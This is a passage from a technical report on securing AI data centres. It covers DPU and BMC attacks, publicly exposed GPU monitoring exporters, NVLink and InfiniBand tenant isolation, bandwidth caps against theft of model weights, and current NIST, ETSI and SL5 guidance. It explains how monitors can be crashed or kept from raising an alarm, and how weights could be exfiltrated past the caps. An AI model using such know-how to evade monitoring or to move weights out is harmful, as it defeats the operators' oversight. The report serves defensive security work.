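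The attacker generally needs access to a network that reaches the DPU or BMC, and the operator must have left certain security settings off. Eclypsium said the attack takes less than a minute and the model's user would not notice it. The company used an NVIDIA platform but said other manufacturers' hardware could have the same problem.

Two independent hardware security experts reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attack was fundamentally the same as other DMA attacks. That similarity makes the attack easier to believe but less novel. CNN did not report a success rate or name the models. Eclypsium's *Technical Blueprint Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* shows that the company also has a commercial interest, since it sells firmware verification for AI infrastructure.

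NVIDIA told CNN that the industry already knew about everything in the scenarios, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium replied that the protections depend on how operators configure and use them.

The configuration is a particular problem for operators who use Argus, because Argus needs wide access to the host's memory, and this may be the same access that makes the attack possible. The IOMMU is the obvious way to block DMA from a DPU, but it can also block Argus's reads. For servers without virtual machines, NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service* tells operators to turn the IOMMU off or set it to passthrough mode, in which it normally doesn't restrict the host's own devices. NVIDIA's other Argus guide calls for passthrough only if the IOMMU is blocking Argus's reads.

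In principle, an IOMMU could give the DPU read-only access to memory. That would suit a monitor and prevent a compromised DPU from altering weights in host memory, although the DPU could still steal them. NVIDIA's instructions do not describe such a setting. The company did not tell CNN which memory protections it meant, so there may be one that works alongside Argus.

NVIDIA makes a stronger claim in its article on BlueField-4, that attackers "cannot tamper with or bypass" the security policies BlueField enforces. This may be true if an attacker controls only the host, but it is not true if the attacker reaches the DPU through its management network. That network therefore needs as much protection as the servers.

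BMCs have a worse security record. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in widely used BMC software, let a remote attacker bypass the login. In June 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, reportedly the first BMC flaw on that list. NVIDIA reports that its own security team obtained a BMC's complete user database, including passwords. These cases show that management hardware is a realistic way into a server, though they do not show an attack on an accelerator link.

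### When monitoring data is open to anyone

A simpler mistake is to leave monitoring software open to the internet. DCGM Exporter, an NVIDIA tool, reads a GPU's usage, memory, power draw and errors and publishes them over the network. It runs on the host, so it isn't an external monitor, but central dashboards often rely on it.

Researchers at the security company Lava scanned the internet four times between March and May 2026. They found more than 2,000 servers that exposed the exporter, covering over 12,000 GPUs at nearly 300 organisations, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*. None of the servers required a login or encrypted the data. The GPUs ranged from consumer cards to NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra B300, and Lava estimated the hardware's value at $100 million.

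About a quarter of these servers also exposed a debugging feature that lets a caller hold a request open for as long as they want. An outsider could send many of these requests at once to use up the exporter's memory and crash it. The operator would then lose its readings of GPU activity, and the extra load could slow training on the same server. Lava's researchers reproduced the problem with NVIDIA's unmodified official container, after first suspecting that operators had misconfigured the tool.

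NVIDIA rated the flaw, CVE-2026-47483, at 8.2 out of 10 and published a bulletin on 28 July 2026. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) recorded no known exploitation at publication. Help Net Security recommends version 4.8.2 or later, in which the debugging feature is off by default, but AhnLab's advisory lists versions "through 4.8.2" as affected. Operators would be safer using a later version and checking the setting themselves.

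Crashing the exporter would mainly create a gap in the operator's records, because the GPU's counters would keep running. If the operator stores only the exporter's readings, a short burst of NVLink traffic during that gap would appear at most as a higher counter total afterwards.

Lava also found 12,096 servers where another common tool, Node Exporter, published details of InfiniBand and RoCE adapters, including their model, firmware version and link state. An attacker could use this data to plan an attack, for example by looking up known flaws in that exact firmware without touching the server. On servers that exposed both tools, the researchers could connect the network details with the GPUs' activity.

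People can easily lose track of who is responsible for what in a rented cluster. The largest group of exposed servers was at the cloud provider Voltage Park, which confirmed that its customers had installed all of the public DCGM Exporters and most of the Node Exporters there.

One version of AMD's own exporter had a potentially more serious flaw. According to AMD, it let a remote user change the GPU's configuration without logging in. The flaw affected only the Debian package, and AMD points out that data centres usually restrict access with firewalls. A tool that only reads counters should not have permission to change settings.

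### What makes a monitor trustworthy

Running a monitor on separate hardware protects it only if that hardware also has separate credentials. If one administrator password works on the host, the BMC and the DPU, an intruder who steals it can control all three. The same applies to NVLink's management software, where an operator can let the collector read from the switches without giving it the credentials that the controller uses to change partitions.

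Another machine also needs to check the monitor's firmware. On a BlueField-3 with the bypass, secure boot no longer guarantees that the DPU runs approved code. Attestation might still expose the altered code, provided a trusted part of the chip measures it before it runs and a remote verifier compares the measurement with approved values. No one appears to have published a test of attestation against Eclypsium's bootkit.

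Telemetry should carry proof of where it came from. NVIDIA notes that NMX can use mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both computers prove their identity with certificates. Argus needs more attention from the operator. It doesn't export its alerts by default, so they stay on the DPU, where an attacker who takes it over can delete them. NVIDIA's basic example for exporting them uses a plain TCP connection with no authentication settings, which is reasonable between two programs on the same DPU but unsafe over a shared network.

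A certificate proves which device sent a reading, but not that the reading is true, so a compromised DPU can send false values with a genuine certificate. To catch this, an operator could compare the number of bytes the DPU reports sending with the number the switch at the other end of the cable counts. The attacker would then have to falsify both counts. For NVLink, the operator could compare GPU and switch counters in the same way, although both counters are in NVIDIA hardware.

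Finally, the operator needs an alarm for missing data, and it has to run on the receiving side. Argus sends an error message if it suffers a critical failure, but it can't send one if an attacker stops it abruptly or cuts its connection. NVIDIA's server management software, NICo, has an alarm of this kind for DPUs. As NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting noDpuLogsWarning Alerts* explains, it goes off when three conditions are true:

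1. The DPU has sent logs at some point in the last 30 days.
2. NICo has received no logs from its management agent on the DPU for 10 minutes.
3. The DPU's metrics endpoint has been down for more than 5 minutes.

Requiring all three reduces false alarms, but an attacker who stopped the agent and left the metrics endpoint running would not trigger the alert. Ten minutes is also long enough to copy a large model many times. For security, an operator could set a separate alarm for each source and have every device send a signed, numbered message every few seconds. Gaps in the numbers would reveal lost messages, and repeated numbers would reveal replayed ones.

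More sensitive alarms for missing logs would often be false. NVIDIA lists ordinary causes, including maintenance, slow reinstallation and a wrong hostname. If each DPU in a 2,500-DPU cluster goes offline for maintenance once a month, about 83 will stop sending data each day. Software could check each gap against the maintenance schedule and temporarily block new jobs on any server whose DPU stops sending data outside planned maintenance.

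## Isolation, bandwidth limits and current guidance

Operators can also reduce the number of attacks they need to detect. If two tenants share no link, neither can use one to spy on the other. If data can only leave the area holding the model very slowly, a thief needs months to copy the weights. The main drawbacks of these limits are idle accelerators and slow connections, and a configuration mistake can undo the protection.

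### A separate rack for each tenant

The strictest form of isolation gives each tenant a whole scale-up fabric, which in NVIDIA's current systems means a rack of 72 GPUs. NVLink does not extend beyond the rack, so other tenants cannot use it to time transfers between these GPUs or probe their caches. The rack also has its own CPUs, which rules out attacks through shared host memory and drivers. Tenants still share the scale-out network, and separate racks do not protect against an intruder inside a tenant's own job.

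When each tenant gets whole 72-GPU racks, the share of GPUs left idle depends on how many the tenant needs. A tenant that needs 1,000 would take 14 racks and leave only 8 of 1,008 GPUs idle. A tenant that needs 80 would take two racks and leave 44% idle, and one that needs 8 would leave 89% idle. If tenants were equally likely to need any number from 1 to 72, about half the GPUs would be idle on average. Operators can avoid much of this waste by giving small tenants separate eight-GPU servers. There appears to be no published measurement of the waste on a real cluster.

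An operator has little to misconfigure while a tenant occupies the rack, but can make mistakes when the rack passes to another tenant. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if the operator does not properly clear GPU memory, the next tenant may be able to read the data left in it. The operator should also check the firmware for malicious changes before the next tenant arrives.

### Partitions inside an NVLink rack

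A cheaper option is to divide the NVSwitch fabric into partitions, so that the switches carry traffic only between GPUs in the same partition. Nine tenants with eight GPUs each could then share one rack instead of occupying nine. Correct partitions block direct reads of another tenant's GPU memory, which also blocks the cache attack over NVLink. Timing attacks through the shared switch chips remain untested, and partitions may not block them.

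Partitions also depend on the fabric manager's settings. An NVL72 rack starts as a single partition, so an operator who forgets to divide it leaves all the tenants connected. With two tenants of 36 GPUs each, 2,592 of the rack's 5,112 sender-receiver pairs would link GPUs of different tenants. A program would still need software permission to reach the other tenant's memory, but there would be no hardware barrier. The switches would report no error, because they would be working as configured.

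A route opened by mistake between tenants is relatively easy to detect. NVIDIA's route audit can list the connections, and the operator can compare them with the list of tenants. One forbidden route is enough for an alarm, so the operator doesn't need a statistical threshold. But an attacker who controls the fabric manager could open a route after one audit and close it before the next.

### UFM's security profiles for InfiniBand

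On InfiniBand, partition keys separate the tenants, but operators also have to protect the messages that manage the fabric. NVIDIA now offers three ready-made profiles in its UFM management software:

- General is a basic configuration for a cluster with one tenant.
- Bare Metal Cloud gives each tenant its own partition.
- Secured Bare Metal Cloud adds randomised management keys, a list of permitted adapter identifiers, authentication for management services and a limit on how many management messages each node can send.

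The third profile addresses the main attacks that Oracle anticipated: impersonating another tenant's adapter, reprogramming the fabric and flooding the subnet manager. However, the message limit covers only management messages, so two tenants' ordinary data can still compete for the same switches. One tenant may therefore be able to slow the other's traffic or measure its timing.

NVIDIA describes tenants on a shared fabric as "cryptographically and logically separated". The word "cryptographically" is misleading because partition keys do not encrypt the data.

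Partitioning InfiniBand should leave few GPUs idle, because the operator can put almost any group of servers in a partition. NVIDIA says the profiles cut setup from hours or days to minutes, but does not give measurements of their effect on network speed.

NVIDIA also acknowledges that InfiniBand's security features remain underused because fewer people understand InfiniBand than Ethernet, and that even a minor error in tenant isolation can expose sensitive data. For example, an operator might leave a shared cluster on the General profile, or put all its tenants in one partition with a storage server and make every tenant a full member, which would let the tenants reach each other as well as the storage.

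A new UFM function, Continuous Security Verification, looks for such errors in the configuration and logs. It gives the fabric a "Security Health Score" and suggests repairs. Including the partition keys in the check is optional, but operators of shared clusters should always do it. A good score means that the settings look right, but the fabric could still be under attack.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

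Isolation between tenants does not help a company that trains models on its own cluster and worries about spies or insiders. The SL5 Task Force recommends that such companies limit outgoing data. The task force is a non-profit group that works with AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest level on a scale that the research organisation RAND introduced in 2024. A system at this level could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

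*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting every system with direct access to the weights in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated network within a single facility. Hardware at the boundary would limit the outgoing data rate, which would prevent theft of the weights "even if attempts go undetected". GPUs inside the enclave could still exchange data at full speed.

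The time needed to steal data is its size in bits divided by the transfer rate. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so stealing it at 1 Gbit/s would take 8,000 seconds. The table also includes the fastest NVLink covert channel that Zhang and colleagues measured on V100 GPUs.

| Rate | 1 TB of weights | 10 KB of source code | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 0.08 milliseconds | 0.26 microseconds |
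| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 0.08 seconds | 0.26 milliseconds |
| 70.59 kbit/s (NVLink covert channel) | 3.6 years | 1.1 seconds | 3.6 milliseconds |

A bandwidth cap gives slow detection methods time to work. If an operator with a 1 Mbit/s cap takes a week to notice a theft, the thief has at most 76 GB, or 7.6% of a 1 TB model. At 1 Gbit/s, the thief could have copied the whole model about 75 times in that week.

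These times can be too optimistic. Reducing each weight from 16 bits to 4 often leaves a usable model and would cut 93 days to 23. A company may keep copies in several enclaves, each with its own cap. A thief with access to ten of them could take a different tenth of the model from each and finish in about nine days, even without compression. The operator therefore has to base the cap on the smallest useful copy of the model and the combined rate of all the exits.

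### What the cap costs

A strict cap also limits legitimate use. A token of English text is about 4 bytes, so 1 Mbit/s can carry about 31,000 tokens per second, enough for roughly 600 simultaneous answers at 50 tokens per second each. Protecting a compressed 250 GB copy for a year would require a cap of about 63 kbit/s, or roughly 40 simultaneous answers. This might be acceptable for a company that uses the model for its own research, but not for a popular chatbot.

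Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to save bandwidth. The operator could remove the model's reasoning text before sending an answer, or combine results inside the enclave and send only a summary. The model could also send out a short plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside the enclave would carry out. The approach works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave. Otherwise, the draft calls for other controls.

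A public service needs a much higher cap, which would let a thief hide weights in seemingly ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a verification scheme meant to increase the time needed for such theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

Training across several sites would be even harder. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects data centres with dedicated fibre so they can train a model together in near real time. The SL5 draft prohibits direct network connections between enclaves and requires any transfer too large for the cap to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some reinforcement learning could work with one physical delivery of gradients a day, but acknowledge that distributed training may be infeasible under this rule.

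Developers already use bandwidth limits in some form. Anthropic listed controls on outgoing bandwidth among the security measures in its May 2025 report on ASL-3, its standard for protecting weights against non-state attackers. Guo and Tomlinson also mention limits at the gateways of some high-security data centres. The SL5 draft does not set an exact threshold, because the threshold depends on the model's size and the expected attacker.

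The most likely configuration mistake is leaving a second outbound connection without a bandwidth cap. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy research institute IAPS, points out that thieves could move weights over the management network as well as the main one. A forgotten 1 Gbit/s connection to the BMCs would cut the time needed to move the weights out from 93 days to 2.2 hours. A person who carries out a storage drive avoids the cap, so the SL5 draft combines the cap with strict building security and a rule that only people with the highest clearance may enter the protected area alone.

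### Small secrets and sabotage

A bandwidth cap protects model weights because they are large, but no practical cap would much delay the theft of an encryption key or of many research ideas. In *Security*, a 2025 talk on protecting data centres and model weights, Thiergart noted that a valuable algorithmic secret may be only a few lines of code. RAND notes that such insights can also leak without a network, through conversations or a visible screen.

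A stolen key can also make the cap less useful. If a company moves its weights between sites on encrypted drives, a thief who takes a drive needs only the key to read it. The company therefore has to keep its keys in hardware that never releases them. The SL5 draft requires this for the accelerators in an enclave.

The cap does nothing against sabotage, because an attacker can alter a gradient or a weight without sending anything out. The attacker may need to send only a short command into the enclave, or none if the malicious code is already there. Thiergart warned in the talk that covert sabotage may have only a gradual effect at first and be very hard to detect. Against sabotage, the SL5 draft relies mainly on signed code, link encryption and inspection of hardware before use.

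### What current guidance requires

There is little government guidance yet on accelerator links. Guo and Tomlinson's NIST draft, SP 800-239, notes the lack of monitoring around accelerators and recommends watching how tenants use the cluster, which data and models they access, and how programs inside it communicate with each other. It does not specify which counters to read, how often to read them or what should trigger an alarm, and it sets no requirements for NVLink or any other link. The draft is a threat analysis that NIST intends as a basis for later guidelines.

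Public comments on the draft of SP 800-239 closed on 25 September 2026. As of 7 October, NIST does not appear to have published a revised version. Finalizing it may take about as long as it did for SP 800-234, NIST's security guidance for high-performance computing. Comments on that draft closed in August 2025, and the final version came out on 4 May 2026, according to NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group*. At the same pace, SP 800-239 would be final around the end of June 2027, and the guidelines based on it would come later.

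SP 800-234 is an overlay that tailors 60 security controls from NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53, to high-performance computing, including AI training (NIST, 2026). It builds on the catalogue's moderate baseline, which is probably too weak for a company that expects attacks by foreign states. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review of existing standards by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, recommends starting from the high-impact baseline and recording where accelerator fabrics need something different.

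NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, but Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that earlier NIST publications became conditions of government contracts and that the final SP 800-239 might too. If its monitoring advice stays this general, an operator could probably comply without monitoring NVLink counters.

More specific advice may come from NIST's work on incident response. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency plans to examine how logging and monitoring should change for AI, including telemetry and forensic evidence. This could lead NIST to update its log-management guide, SP 800-92.

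The European standards body ETSI has published TS 104 033, a technical specification for AI computing platforms. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) reports that, under the specification, shared accelerators should keep users and workloads apart and platforms should store AI-related logs securely. Operators could use the partitions described above to meet part of the isolation requirement.

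The SL5 draft is much more specific, requiring hardware encryption on all links between accelerators in a Weight Enclave, such as NVLink and UALink. Each accelerator must also be able to block the host from its memory, whatever software the host runs. Thiergart and colleagues say NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs do not meet this requirement, because their memory isolation and code checks depend on the CPU's secure environment. The Fabricked attack on AMD's confidential virtual machines illustrates the risk of this dependence.

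The draft also covers an attack that link encryption cannot prevent. A compromised host might combine several individually approved operations to export data from an accelerator. Firmware could prevent this by allowing operations only in an approved order. Another option is to merge the operations into larger programs and verify that these cannot leak data, even in combination.

The SL5 document is a preliminary version 0.1, and the task force has no power to enforce it. Its listed contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, but it states that being listed does not mean endorsement. It also leaves open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

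### Better telemetry or less need for it

Recommendations differ on what to do first. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, stresses that accelerator fabrics lack points where an operator can inspect traffic or enforce rules, and it wants manufacturers and researchers to develop them. It studied data centres with a single owner and tenant, where separating tenants does not help. An operator there still needs evidence to investigate an insider or a suspicious training run. Better telemetry could also expose mistakes in tenant isolation.

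Thiergart puts more weight on design, arguing that reaching SL5 will require radically simpler systems because every additional component gives an attacker another possible way in. The bandwidth cap follows the same reasoning, since it limits the loss even when every monitor fails. But Thiergart calls this a massive infrastructure effort, and new hardware security features take years to develop. An operator with racks already in service may be able to get better counters sooner than a new accelerator.

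For preventing weight theft, the case for a built-in bandwidth cap is stronger than the case for detection. An operator can calculate how long a cap will delay a thief who uses the capped exits, even without knowing the thief's method. No detector for NVLink attacks has a published detection rate, and the Foundation for American Innovation acknowledges that ordinary monitoring may not work at NVLink speeds. A cap also needs far less telemetry, because the operator measures a few slow exits instead of more than a thousand fast links in every rack.

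Sabotage differs from weight theft because neither a bandwidth cap nor link encryption would stop a change made inside a GPU or switch. Money for better telemetry would therefore do more good spent on detecting sabotage than on trying to recognise stolen weights among normal NVLink traffic.

Isolation can also make telemetry more useful. If two partitions should exchange no traffic, a single packet between them would justify an alarm, provided the switch can report it.
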